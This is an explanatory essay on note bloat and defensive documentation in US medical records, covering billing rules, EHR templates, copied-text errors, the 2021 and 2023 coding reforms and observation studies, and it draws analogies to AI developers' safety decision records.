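# Defensive Documentation and Note Bloat in Medicine, and What They Predict for AI Safety Records

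## What clinical notes and AI safety records are for

A clinical note is a written account by a doctor, nurse or other clinician of a meeting with a patient. US clinicians now write most of their notes in an electronic health record (EHR), the software used to write, store and read patients' records. The people treating the patient use these notes, and courts, insurers and regulators have come to rely on them too. Doctors complain of note bloat, in which repeated or clinically unhelpful text makes notes long and hard to read. Some of that text comes from defensive documentation, writing done mainly to protect the writer against a lawsuit, complaint or audit. AI developers have recently begun to keep records for a similar purpose, explaining why they judged a model safe enough to release. Researchers have already studied some of what happened to such records in medicine.

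### A note and its parts

The invented note below records a 58-year-old woman's visit to her family doctor about a cough. Its last column, which a real note would normally lack, shows where the text came from.

| Part | Text | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for visit | Cough. | Typed today |
| History | Three weeks of dry cough, worse at night, no fever. Began lisinopril for blood pressure six weeks ago. | Typed today |
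| Past and social history | High blood pressure. Left knee pain. Does not smoke. | Copied from a note of last March |
| Review of systems | No chest pain, breathlessness or weight loss. All other systems negative. | Template |
| Examination | Chest clear. | Typed today |
| Examination, continued | Heart sounds normal. Abdomen soft. Reflexes normal. | Template |
| Assessment | Cough, probably a side effect of lisinopril: it began after the drug did, and there is no sign of infection. | Typed today |
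| Plan | Stop lisinopril, start losartan. Chest X-ray if still coughing in four weeks. | Typed today |

The history is the patient's story as the doctor recorded it. The review of systems is a checklist of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. The examination covers what the doctor found by looking, listening and touching. The assessment is the doctor's judgment of what is wrong, and the plan is what she intends to do about it.

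A template is pre-written text or a set of fields that the software inserts and the clinician edits or leaves alone. Copied text comes from an earlier note, either pasted in by the clinician or carried forward by the software. Neither is improper in itself. Kuhn, Basch and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century*, an American College of Physicians position paper, that doctors used stock phrases for normal findings in paper notes too. They accept text inserted with one click as long as the signed note matches what happened during the visit.

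### Who reads it

The most obvious reader of the note is the next clinician, who needs to know that the doctor suspected lisinopril was causing the cough and wanted an X-ray if it continued. An insurer reads the same note to decide whether the visit justified the fee.

A court may read a clinical note years after it was written. Judges tend to trust an unaltered record made at the time over anyone's memory. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this leads doctors to write down more findings, including negative ones, and to state more clearly what they were thinking and why they chose or rejected a treatment. So fear of a lawsuit can push a doctor to explain her reasoning as well as to pad the note.

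Quality auditors want facts in coded fields that a computer can count, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading. Since April 2021, a federal rule has also given US patients quick access to their own notes. Wise (2024), in *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, collects surveys of how doctors responded. In one large US survey, 21% of specialists and 26% of primary care clinicians said they had changed how they list the diagnoses they are considering, and 22% of physicians thought their notes had become less valuable to colleagues. These are self-reports, as Wise acknowledges, so the notes may have changed more or less than respondents said.

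Still, these readers agree on much of what makes a note good. In *Quality of outpatient clinical notes*, Hanson, Stephens and colleagues (2012) put the question to 163 clinicians, nurses and other staff, administrators and patients at six US military health facilities. All four groups wanted notes to be concise, accurate and explanatory, meaning that a reader can follow the clinician's thinking. Only clinicians and administrators cared whether a note translated easily into billing codes, and only patients asked for their problems in order of priority. Staff took "accurate" to mean correct and up to date, while patients took it to mean honest and faithful to what they had told the doctor. Most of the patients had never seen a note about themselves, so their answers reflect what they hoped for more than what they had experienced.

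### Weed's record, the payment rules and the EHR subsidy

In the early 1900s, leading hospitals introduced structured forms so that they could analyze their records. Kuhn and colleagues describe physicians who complained about losing room for guesses and doubts, and who began writing in the margins and on the backs of the tables.

Lawrence Weed, an American physician, called for a more organized medical record in *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (1968). Progress notes at the time covered all of a patient's conditions together, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*, a paper on software built around his method. Weed gave each problem a small note with four parts, which medical students still learn as SOAP, for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the examination and tests find), assessment and plan. In the invented case, the cough and the blood pressure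 would be separate problems, and the change of drug would appear under both. A doctor following only the blood pressure would then learn why the patient no longer takes lisinopril.

Besides tidy files, Weed wanted the student to go "through the labor of organizing his thoughts" (quoted by Wise). By 1973, 73% of US medical schools taught some form of his method. In a 2021 editorial, *Clinical Thinking via Electronic Note Templates*, Savoy, Frankel and Weiner argue that clinicians often reach a diagnosis by writing the note. This is an observation, and they add that the link between building a note and making a decision still needs study. If they are right, a ready-made assessment could leave the doctor doing less thinking and the reader with less information.

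Weed's method made notes longer. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the longer notes probably saved later readers enough time to make up for the extra writing, though they present this as conventional wisdom and don't measure it. Length alone is therefore weak evidence that a note is bad.

The next change came from billing. An auditor could easily confirm that a surgeon had operated, but for an ordinary visit there was little besides the doctor's word on how hard it had been. The government's answer, which organized medicine at first supported, was to tie the fee to the note. HHS's *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* (1995), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, named three key components of a visit: history, examination and medical decision-making. A second version followed in 1997. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans,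 accepted either, and CMS's *Documentation Guidelines for E&M Services* shows that in 2005 its reviewers were still applying whichever favored the doctor. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the agency that runs the scheme.)

Much of the grading was counting, as CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) sets out:

- An "extended" account of the present illness needed at least four descriptive elements from a list of eight, such as location, severity and duration. (The 1997 version also accepted the status of three chronic conditions.)
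- A "complete" review of systems covered at least ten of fourteen body systems. The doctor had to write out the relevant answers, but could cover the rest with a remark that all other systems were negative.
- A "comprehensive" general examination meant findings on eight or more organ systems under the 1995 version. Under the 1997 version it meant at least nine, with two listed items for each.

By these rules the invented note contains a comprehensive history, the highest of four grades. The nineteen words the doctor typed cover quality, timing, duration and context. The template adds a complete review of systems, and the copied line adds one item of past history and one of social history, which was enough for a returning patient.

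Decision-making also counted, and CMS graded its complexity by the number of possible diagnoses or treatments, the amount of data and the risk to the patient. CMS let doctors leave the diagnosis implicit in the plan, so a doctor could get credit for a complex decision without explaining why she had made it.

The guide's first principle is "If it is not documented, it has not been done." CMS also warned doctors against choosing a billing level by the volume of their notes, which suggests it knew some would be tempted to. Kuhn and colleagues describe the result as a two-step job, in which the doctor cares for the patient and then "backfills" a note to fit the format. They speak for the doctors who had to do this, so they are not neutral, but the counting rules make their account easy to believe. The rules also did not settle what a visit was worth. Kuhn and colleagues cite a federal audit,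 reported in 2014, in which 26% of claims for visits carried too high a code and 14.5% too low a one. The counts of history and examination governed payment for office visits until a 2021 reform based it on decision-making or time.

Software makes it easy to remember to add boilerplate, which is tedious on paper. According to Kuhn and colleagues, help with coding was the original business case for EHRs. In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, which paid doctors and hospitals to adopt them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) put the incentive payments at over $22.5 billion and said that, from 2015, Medicare would penalize doctors and hospitals that failed to show "meaningful use" of a certified system. Meaningful use had its own requirements, including data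 for insurers' quality measures.

The inspectors worried that a single click could now produce extensive findings, and that handwriting and other clues to authorship had largely disappeared. They surveyed the 18 contractors that paid and policed Medicare claims. Fifteen said they could spot excess documentation in an EHR, but only nine said they could spot copied text, which may show up only when a reviewer compares several notes. The audit that Kuhn and colleagues cite found no significant difference in coding errors between doctors using paper and doctors using EHRs, so although the software made bloat easier, it did not clearly make bills less accurate.

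### Safety decision records

A safety decision record states what an AI developer decided about a model's risk, on what evidence and why. It may go to a regulator. For example, signatories of the EU Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on a model, called a Model Report. It may also be public, like a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The developer's own staff need the record as the next clinician needs a note, because they may have to decide about a successor model or work out what went wrong with this one. Regulators and outside evaluators read it as auditors read clinical notes. A court might ask what the developer knew at the time of release. Customers and the public, like patients, bear the consequences of decisions that somebody else made.

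### Padding, false entries and missing reasons

A faithful record reports what was done and the considerations that actually decided the matter. A record can fall short of this by containing false entries, which state things that did not happen or are not true, or by having missing reasons, which means it omits the considerations that decided the matter. Padding is text that does not help a reader with the matter at hand. It is a separate fault, because a padded record may still be faithful.

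People often treat false and irrelevant material in notes as the same problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General defines "overdocumentation" as inserting "false or irrelevant" material to support a higher bill, so the term covers both lies and harmless irrelevance. The PDQI-9, a rating scale for electronic notes, is more precise because it scores qualities such as accurate, thorough, succinct and synthesized separately, from 1 to 5. But a rater cannot judge every quality from the note alone. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* dropped the scale's "up-to-date" item because the study had not collected the patients' other recent notes. False entries pose the same difficulty, because the words "abdomen soft" don't show whether anyone touched the abdomen.

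If the woman with the cough still does not smoke, and her doctor really did ask every question and test every reflex, then every line of the note is true. The assessment also explains the change of drug. The note's only fault is padding, which makes the next doctor read about a knee, an abdomen and some reflexes to find out about the lisinopril.

A version of the note without the template text and the knee would be short and well reasoned. But if the patient had taken up smoking over the summer, three copied words in it would be false. The error would matter because a doctor who knew about the smoking might have ordered the X-ray at once.

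Suppose a patient's whole note reads, "Dry cough for three weeks. Chest clear. Stop lisinopril, start losartan." The note is accurate and concise, but a reader cannot tell whether the doctor changed the drug because of the cough or because the patient's blood pressure was still too high. A colleague who guesses wrong may put her back on lisinopril. Adding the missing headings would not be enough. *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool*, a viewpoint article, points out that a trainee can complete every part of a SOAP note and still leave out the thinking behind the assessment and plan.

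In a harder case, the doctor puts off the X-ray because the clinic's machine is broken, but writes that she is waiting because the chest is clear and there is no fever. The note is brief, its findings are correct and the reason it gives is respectable, but it is not the reason she decided to wait. A recording of the visit would not expose this unless she happened to mention the machine.

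## How outpatient notes grew, and the 2021 US billing reform

Doctors complained about long notes for years before anyone published a careful count. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of EHR software, had estimated that its customers' notes doubled in length between 2009 and 2018, but it did not explain its method. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) covered the same ten years in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* and explained how they counted. They used notes from office visits at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), an academic medical center in Portland.

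### Ten years of notes at one hospital

The researchers randomly chose 200,000 OHSU patients with at least two primary care visits and collected the notes from their office visits in 46 specialties. The sample had 2.7 million notes by 6,228 authors, covering about a third of OHSU's office visits in that decade. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, a rise of 60%. Growth was slowest in primary care (50%) and fastest in the adult specialties (84%). A switch from paper can't explain the growth, because OHSU had installed its EHR by 2006 and kept it throughout.

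A longer note might contain more information, so the researchers also measured redundancy. They defined it as the share of a note's words that appear, in the same order, in the same author's previous note on that patient. A program aligned the two notes to find the matching runs of words.

Suppose the March note for the woman with the cough included "High blood pressure. Left knee pain. Does not smoke." Today's note reads, "High blood pressure. Left knee pain. Does not smoke. Dry cough for three weeks. Chest clear. Stop lisinopril, start losartan." The first nine of its 20 words match the March note, so its redundancy is 45%. If both notes also contain the template line "All other systems negative," 13 of 24 words match, and redundancy rises to 54%.

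At OHSU, median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Multiplying median redundancy by median note length gives an estimate of 192 repeated and 209 new words in a typical 2009 note, and 377 repeated and 265 new words in a typical 2018 note. These estimates are approximate because the redundancy figures come from a smaller set of notes, but they suggest that about three-quarters of the added text was repetition.

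The set was smaller, at 1.05 million notes, because the researchers could calculate redundancy only where there was an earlier note by the same author. This leaves out first visits and most changes of doctor. The measure counts text pasted from a colleague's note as new, but it counts a finding as repeated even if the doctor checked it again and recorded it in the same words. Redundancy therefore measures how much of a note its regular readers have seen before, whether or not the note is true. A repeated "does not smoke" gets the same score even if the patient has started smoking since the earlier note.

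For 2017 and 2018, the EHR also logged how each character got into the note. In 2018 the average note was 29.4% typed, 14.7% copied and 55.9% templated. Templates supplied nearly four times as much text as copying at OHSU, although complaints about note bloat often focus on copy and paste.

Rule and colleagues then looked for what went with longer notes:

- Notes for visits billed at level 4 were 27.9% longer than notes for level 3 visits, which paid less.
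- Residents and fellows, who are doctors still in specialist training, wrote notes 26.3% longer than other authors did. Their notes were also 7 percentage points less redundant, so the extra length was not just repetition.
- Each later year of joining OHSU went with notes 1.8% longer. A clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than a similar colleague who had joined in 2005, with both writing in the same year.
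- Each extra percentage point of copied text went with a 1.5% longer note, and each extra point of templated text with a 1.6% longer one.

These findings come from one hospital using one EHR, and they don't prove cause. The billing result is consistent with doctors padding notes to earn more, but sicker patients also need longer notes and more expensive visits, and the researchers did not adjust for how ill the patients were. Templates may make notes longer, or doctors who have a lot to write may be more likely to use templates. The researchers had not expected the effect of joining year and could not explain it. One guess is that newcomers set up their templates when the software could already import more, while doctors who joined earlier kept their old ones.

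A doctor who has never met the patient has to deal with the whole file. *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of 730,968 emergency department visits, counted the words already on file when each patient arrived. The median was 12,011 in 2010 and 58,662 in 2022, about the length of a short novel. Most of the increase came from files containing more notes, as the median number rose from 91 to 359. Some growth is inevitable as electronic files get older.

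### Copied text that goes out of date

Repeated text may still be accurate. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, using notes from OHSU's medical intensive care unit. A patient's condition there can change overnight and make yesterday's sentence wrong. Residents write most of the unit's notes, and between 2017 and 2022 their median daily note grew by 21%, from 9,196 to 11,092 characters. The copied share rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Far more of the text was copied than in OHSU's outpatient notes.

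One reviewer then checked 173 notes that residents wrote in 2022. The reviewer saw only the copied text and compared it with drug records, test results, scan reports and signed orders from the 24 hours before the doctor finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that had been ordered but was missing from the plan. Another 28% contradicted the record. For example, one note said the team was withholding a drug that the patient was still getting.

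The remaining 11% were temporal errors, meaning statements that were no longer accurate when the doctor finished the note. In one note, the doctor wrote that a patient's blood oxygen had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The oxygen level had since fallen, and the team had restarted the drug.

Temporal errors were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect) and less common in notes with a larger share of templated text (−0.19). Both correlations are weak, and they are not independent, because a larger share of templated text leaves a smaller share for copied text. The reviewer looked for errors only in the copied text and would have missed a template line declaring an unexamined abdomen soft, so the study does not show that templated text is accurate.

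Still, there is good reason to expect the difference, because copied text stays the same while some templates fetch new data each time. All of these notes got their recent laboratory results that way. The typical risk with a template is that it inserts a normal finding nobody checked. A hospital that treats copied and templated text as the same problem could remove the more current text.

The other kinds of error did not vary with the source of the text. The total number of errors also did not rise with the length of the note. The count of omissions may be too high, because a doctor could have typed the missing item in a part of the note that the reviewer couldn't see.

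### What the 2021 reform changed

Before 2021, US billing rules for office visits rewarded long histories and examinations. The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the codes doctors use to bill, revised them and said it wanted to free doctors from "time-wasting note bloat and box checking." CMS adopted the revision, which took effect on January 1, 2021. History and examination no longer count toward the billing level, which doctors now choose by medical decision-making or total time.

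Clinicians still have to take a history and examine the patient, but only as far as is medically appropriate, as CMS (2019) had announced. The American College of Surgeons' *2021 Office E/M Coding Changes* compares the old and new wording. One code for a new patient used to describe a visit that typically involved 45 minutes face to face. It now requires either a medically appropriate history or examination and a moderate level of decision-making, or 45 to 59 minutes of total time that day, which can include reading the file and writing the note.

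The level of decision-making depends on the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviews and the risk of complications. Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier (2022), in *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, give examples from neurology. The level is low for a migraine patient starting one drug, and moderate for a patient with new seizures who needs a scan and a change of medication. It is high for a patient with poorly controlled epilepsy and a brain lesion who needs a scan, long recordings of brain activity and a surgeon's opinion.

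Decision-making had always counted towards the fee, so the reform mostly removed requirements. The doctor treating the cough could now leave the normal reflexes, the soft abdomen and "All other systems negative" out of the note without losing money.

### Time and length after the reform

This made the reform a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing notes from before and after it. If doctors had been writing long notes because insurers paid for them, notes should have become shorter once insurers stopped paying for length.

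The reform's effect on note length is hard to isolate because the rules changed for everyone on the same day, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They also changed during the pandemic, and three months before the federal rule that gave patients quick access to their notes. That rule may have made notes longer, offsetting any reduction from the reform. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider’s documentation change* found that oncology progress notes grew by about 500 characters after patients could read them, including about 160 in the assessment and plan.

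Billing changed at once. Over the first months of the reform, Nate Apathy and colleagues followed more than 300,000 outpatient clinicians who used Epic. He describes the results in a post for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Clinicians billed fewer visits at level 3 and more at levels 4 and 5, the two most expensive. The share of visits that dermatologists billed at level 4 rose from 22% to 34%. But notes stayed about as long and took about as much time to write.

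Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, allowed more time for habits to change. They used activity logs from 18,392 physicians on the Cerner EHR, the other large US system, to compare late 2020 with early and late 2021. At first physicians saved no time, and family doctors took 4.8 seconds longer per visit. After a year, documentation time per visit had fallen by 16.2 seconds in internal medicine, 13.8 in family medicine, 12.6 in cardiology and 6.6 in orthopedics. CMS had predicted a saving of only 19 seconds.

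Even those seconds may have little to do with the reform, because documentation time was already falling slightly before it began. The pattern across specialties also looks more like a general decline than an effect of the reform. Orthopedists bill relatively few visits of the kind the reform covered, so they should have gained least. Yet on the published averages, their documentation time fell by about 4.3%, compared with 4.1% for family doctors and 4.5% for internists.

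Epic researchers Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) tracked note length over a longer period in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, measuring 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. Average length rose by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters. About 40% of the clinicians shortened their notes, but increases among the others outweighed those reductions.

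The reform may still have slowed the growth in note length. An 8.1% rise over three years is less than 3% a year, whereas OHSU's median had grown by more than 5% a year in the decade before, and Epic's estimate of a doubling works out at about 8% a year. But these figures come from different clinicians and different ways of measuring, and none of them shows how long notes would have been in 2023 under the old rules.

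Bartelt and colleagues also found that the time spent on each note fell by 11%, from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes, even as the notes got longer. Sam Butler, an Epic physician and coauthor, suspects that this was a fluke, according to the Journal of AHIMA's *Despite Clinical Documentation Changes, Note Bloat Remains*. But a longer note can take less time to write when a click can insert several paragraphs.

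The activity logs also do not show how much time goes to each part of a note. If a doctor dropped the review of systems and spent that time explaining her diagnosis in the note, the logs would show no time saved. Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) reports on an AMA editorial that similarly described note length and time as imperfect measures of the burden on doctors. The editorial called for studies of note quality and interviews with physicians.

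In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 87 primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Of those who answered, 84% said they spent less time and effort on the review of systems, and 41% said the same of the history and examination. But 27% reported more work on the assessment and plan, where doctors should record their reasoning. Doctors rated their writing as slightly more clinical and less about billing than in 2020 (6.3 on a ten-point scale, up from 5.7).

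These answers are only weak evidence that effort moved from checklists to reasoning. The researchers found no significant link between the time doctors felt they had saved and the change in their logs. The AMA, which had written the new codes, paid for the study and had employed three of its authors. The university had trained its doctors in the new rules, so other hospitals might see less change. The researchers did not read the notes to see whether the reasoning in them had improved.

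### Emergency departments in 2023

The same approach took effect in emergency departments in January 2023. Under the new wording, which Adler (2023) quotes in a talk for emergency physicians, the extent of the history and examination "is NOT an element in selection of codes." In one of the talk's examples, a 22-year-old fainted on a treadmill. The history is only a few lines long, but it includes the family detail a doctor would most need to know, which is that the patient's father died suddenly at 42.

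Billing levels rose, as they had in 2021. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* (Coleska, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three months of 2023 with the same months of the two previous years in five departments. Level 4 visits rose by about 7 percentage points and level 5 by about 1.5, while level 3 fell by about 8. Billing for critical care, where the rules had not changed, stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that patients had simply become sicker.

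The authors think doctors were getting credit for things that had not counted before. For instance, a visit for a minor injury may now reach level 3 if the note explains why the doctor did not order a scan, or why she considered a narcotic and decided against it. This gives doctors a stronger financial reason to record their reasoning than the old rules did, but also a financial reason to write that they considered a narcotic when they did not.

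Two health systems, each with nine emergency departments, rewrote their note templates for the new rules and got opposite results. *New Coding Guidelines Reduce Emergency Department Note Bloat* (Marshall, Strony and colleagues, 2023) describes the change at Geisinger, in Pennsylvania, and EB Medicine's *Did the new CMS 2023 documentation guidelines for Emergency Medicine reduce note* gives the details. Geisinger replaced past histories and test results with links and made the review of systems optional. The average note fell to 1,195 words, from earlier averages of between 1,783 and 2,067. The published reduction of 872 words matches the drop from the highest of those averages. The drop from the lowest is 588 words, still about a third of the earlier length.

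Average writing time at Geisinger fell from 4.80 to 4.44 minutes per note, which the researchers did not consider a significant change. Clinicians save little time when the software stops inserting text that they never had to type. Readers benefit more, though it is unknown whether the shorter notes caused any problems in patients' care.

*Standardization of Emergency Department Clinical Note Templates* (Evans, Bunn and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECU Health, in North Carolina, replaced six older templates with a single default. Doctors could still use their own templates, but they used the new one for 82% of visits. The average note grew from 7,481 to 7,945 characters.

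ECU's committee kept any item that readers would find clinically useful, that a regulator required or that coders needed for billing. It also added tools for recording decision-making, including pick lists and a form that turns clicks into text. The extra length may therefore include reasoning, but Evans and colleagues did not assess its quality, and a sentence from a pick list is weaker evidence of what a doctor thought than one she wrote herself. ECU also had less to cut, because its old notes were already close to the length of Geisinger's after the change, assuming about six characters a word.

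### Why most notes stayed long

Payment may have been the main cause of long notes, and doctors and hospitals may have kept writing them after the 2021 reform because they had built the old rules into their templates and habits. The evidence on templates favors this explanation over the alternative that payment was never the main cause.

At Geisinger, notes became much shorter when the template and the billing rules changed together. The internal medicine residency at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist offers a better test of the template's effect, because it did not update its templates until April 2023, more than two years after the office-visit reform. *Effects of Aligning Residency Note Templates with CMS Evaluation and Management Documentation* compared notes from the summers before and after the update. Notes became 882 characters shorter, again with no significant saving in time. The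 billing rules for office visits were the same in both summers, but the rules for hospital care had changed in between.

Offering a template may achieve less than making it the default. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices*, nine primary care clinics introduced new templates in 2021, and note length did not change significantly overall. Notes did get shorter among clinicians who had used a new template at least once, but they may already have wanted to write less. Epic's data are consistent with this, since organizations whose notes became shorter had cut back on copying and on the tools that pull data into notes. All of these are before-and-after comparisons, so their exact figures are uncertain, but together they make software defaults the best-supported explanation.

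Habit is harder to separate from software, because a template is partly a stored habit. Butler told the Journal of AHIMA that his profession had succeeded in "educating this generation of physicians that long notes were essential" for the best pay. Apathy also suspects that clinicians need time to change a style developed over years. This is consistent with the quick change in billing, since an organization can change how it assigns codes without any doctor writing differently. In the AMA's *Streamline EM documentation targeting note bloat*, a physician addresses both habit and software by telling colleagues to abandon their old templates, write a few notes from a blank screen and then build new templates around what they needed.

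AAOS's *The Who, What, When, Where, Why, and How of 2021 CPT E/M*, a guide for orthopedic surgeons, explains that the change covers private insurers as well as Medicare, because federal law requires all health plans to use the current codes. But Butler thinks many doctors still expect insurers to reject short notes, and he suggests they will need to see a few months of unchanged payments before they believe otherwise. This is one experienced person's impression, and the studies of the reform did not test it.

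The reform also did not address malpractice lawsuits. *Addressing Note Bloat*, a paper on emergency medicine, lists malpractice risk alongside billing and software as a cause of long notes. Geisinger's clinicians were no safer from being sued in 2023 than before, yet their notes lost at least a third of their words, so fear of lawsuits cannot explain all of the text that was removed. Much of that text was still one click away, though, which may have reassured them. Fear could also explain some of the 1,195 words that remained.

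## Notes checked against observation and recordings

Researchers need a separate account of a visit to check whether the doctor did what she wrote down, because a word count cannot show this. They have observed visits in person, recorded the conversations, or sent in actors posing as patients. They can then look for false entries and for omissions, which are things that happened but were left out of the note.

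### Nine emergency doctors under observation

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed residents in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals. They checked only the review of systems and the physical examination, because doctors often fill these parts of the note with automatic text but more commonly dictate or type the history and decision-making. The results therefore describe the parts of a note most likely to be wrong, and we can infer little from them about the rest.

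The researchers watched each resident see ten patients at each hospital. Two audio recorders ran in the examination room while an observer ticked off each maneuver on a checklist. Two of the 12 observers were senior emergency physicians, and the other ten were undergraduates who had trained for the task and scored above 97% on a video test.

The researchers told the residents it was a time-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients, because doctors who expect someone to check their notes may write them more carefully. The patients knew the study's real purpose. When the researchers revealed it to the residents, three of the 12 withdrew their data over privacy concerns, leaving nine residents and 180 encounters.

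The scoring favored the residents. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers classified it in whichever way gave the most systems for the conversation and the fewest for the note. Even so, the median note recorded a review of 14 systems, while the median conversation covered five. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 documented systems (38.5%).

Much of the gap comes from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which residents wrote in some form in 97 of the 177 notes in this part of the study. Berdahl and colleagues counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. On their published totals, residents who used the sentence named about seven systems each, and the other seven were counted only because of it. Ignoring the sentence removes 657 systems from the count, and the recordings had confirmed only 48 of those. The recordings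 confirmed 54.2% of the remaining 1,304.

How bad the 38.5% looks depends on how one reads that sentence. The billing rules accepted it in place of a list, so some residents may have thought of it as a formula for getting paid. But the next doctor to read it is still being told that someone asked. Residents who used it discussed a median of five systems, barely more than the four discussed by residents who listed every system. The 54.2% is not reassuring either, because nearly half of the systems residents named individually had no support in the recording.

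The researchers excluded physical examination findings that an observer could not check. "Lungs clear to auscultation" was checkable because it implies that the doctor put a stethoscope on the patient's chest, but "respirations unlabored" requires only a glance, which an observer cannot verify. Observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 body systems with checkable findings in the notes (53.2%). The median note had checkable findings for eight systems, and observers confirmed a median of 5.5. Eight was enough for a "comprehensive" examination under the 1995 billing rules, but the researchers did not collect billing codes, so they could not tell whether the residents were aiming for that number.

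Human scribes, who write the note on the doctor's behalf, made little difference. Observation confirmed 36.7% of the review of systems and 53.6% of the examination with a scribe, compared with 40.1% and 52.8% without one. The study was too small to detect modest differences, and scribes worked at only one of the two hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals could have hidden an effect. Still, the same nine residents worked at both, so the scribes could not have been paired with better doctors. The residents and their supervisors could edit what a scribe wrote, but the unsupported entries stayed in.

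### The reason for the visit

Berdahl and colleagues also asked whether the unsupported entries occurred where they could do harm. For three groups of complaints and three body regions, they counted how often a documented examination of each region lacked support.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
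| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

When a patient came in with an abdominal or genitourinary complaint, the resident nearly always examined that region, and only 3 of 55 entries about it lacked support. For the same group of patients, 27 of 33 entries about the ears, nose and throat lacked support. Adding up all the counts gives 7 unsupported entries out of 101 (7%) where the examination matched the complaint, and 75 out of 155 (48%) where it did not.

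The table suggests that emergency doctors examined what they needed for the decision and filled in findings for the rest of the body from other text. The false entries were mostly for the parts of the body that mattered least to the decision, so the 53.2% probably doesn't mean that doctors were making decisions on findings they had half made up.

These results call for caution because nobody has validated this way of measuring relevance, and some cells have very small counts. Three body regions and three groups of complaints are also too crude to show reliably which examinations were relevant. For example, a third of the abdominal examinations recorded for patients with chest pain or breathlessness lacked support, but those examinations may have been relevant, since abdominal problems can cause chest pain.

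An entry that is irrelevant today may also matter to a later reader. If the woman with the cough from the invented note came back a month later with a swollen abdomen, a surgeon might check the earlier "abdomen soft" to see whether the swelling was new. Only the reason for the earlier visit would hint that the entry was template text.

The observers may also have missed things. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain might look into the throat for two seconds, and an undergraduate observer could easily fail to notice. The observers did confirm all eight ear, nose and throat examinations in patients with ear, nose or throat complaints, so they could recognize one, but those examinations were probably longer. They also followed only the resident. A supervising physician also signed the final note, and anything the supervisor examined alone could have counted as unsupported.

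Another bias runs the opposite way, because the residents knew they were being watched, and doctors under observation probably examine patients more thoroughly than usual. Three of the original twelve residents withdrew, and their notes may have been better or worse than the others. The nine who remained all came from one residency program, so the percentages may not hold for experienced doctors or for other hospitals. The evidence does seem fairly solid that residents kept their habits from one hospital to the other, since each resident's notes were about as accurate at both.

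### Actors with hidden recorders

Having an actor secretly record the visit avoids some of these problems, because the doctor sees no observer in the room. *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 outpatient notes by 36 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) physicians with recordings made this way. Ninety percent of the notes contained at least one error. The physicians left out 455 findings and recorded 181 that never took place.

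Despite their many omissions, 21 of the notes justified a higher billing level than the recordings did, and only four justified a lower one. The notes supported level 4 for 40 visits, while the recordings supported it for 23. The item counts in the old billing rules probably explain the imbalance. A few false entries could lift a note over the threshold, while leaving out something the patient had mentioned often didn't lower the level. Weiner and colleagues warn against generalizing from a small group of VA physicians.

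Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, used the same method in 217 visits to 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. They sorted each expected action into one of four categories. Take asking about depression:

- If the doctor asked and wrote it down, the entry was correct.
- If she asked but did not write it down, the action was undocumented.
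- If she neither asked nor claimed to have asked, the action was unperformed.
- If she did not ask but wrote that she had, the entry was fictitious.

If a clinician does not perform an action and the note does not record it, the care may be poor, but the note is accurate. A reviewer who has only the note cannot tell whether a missing action was not performed or just not documented, or whether a recorded entry is correct or fictitious.

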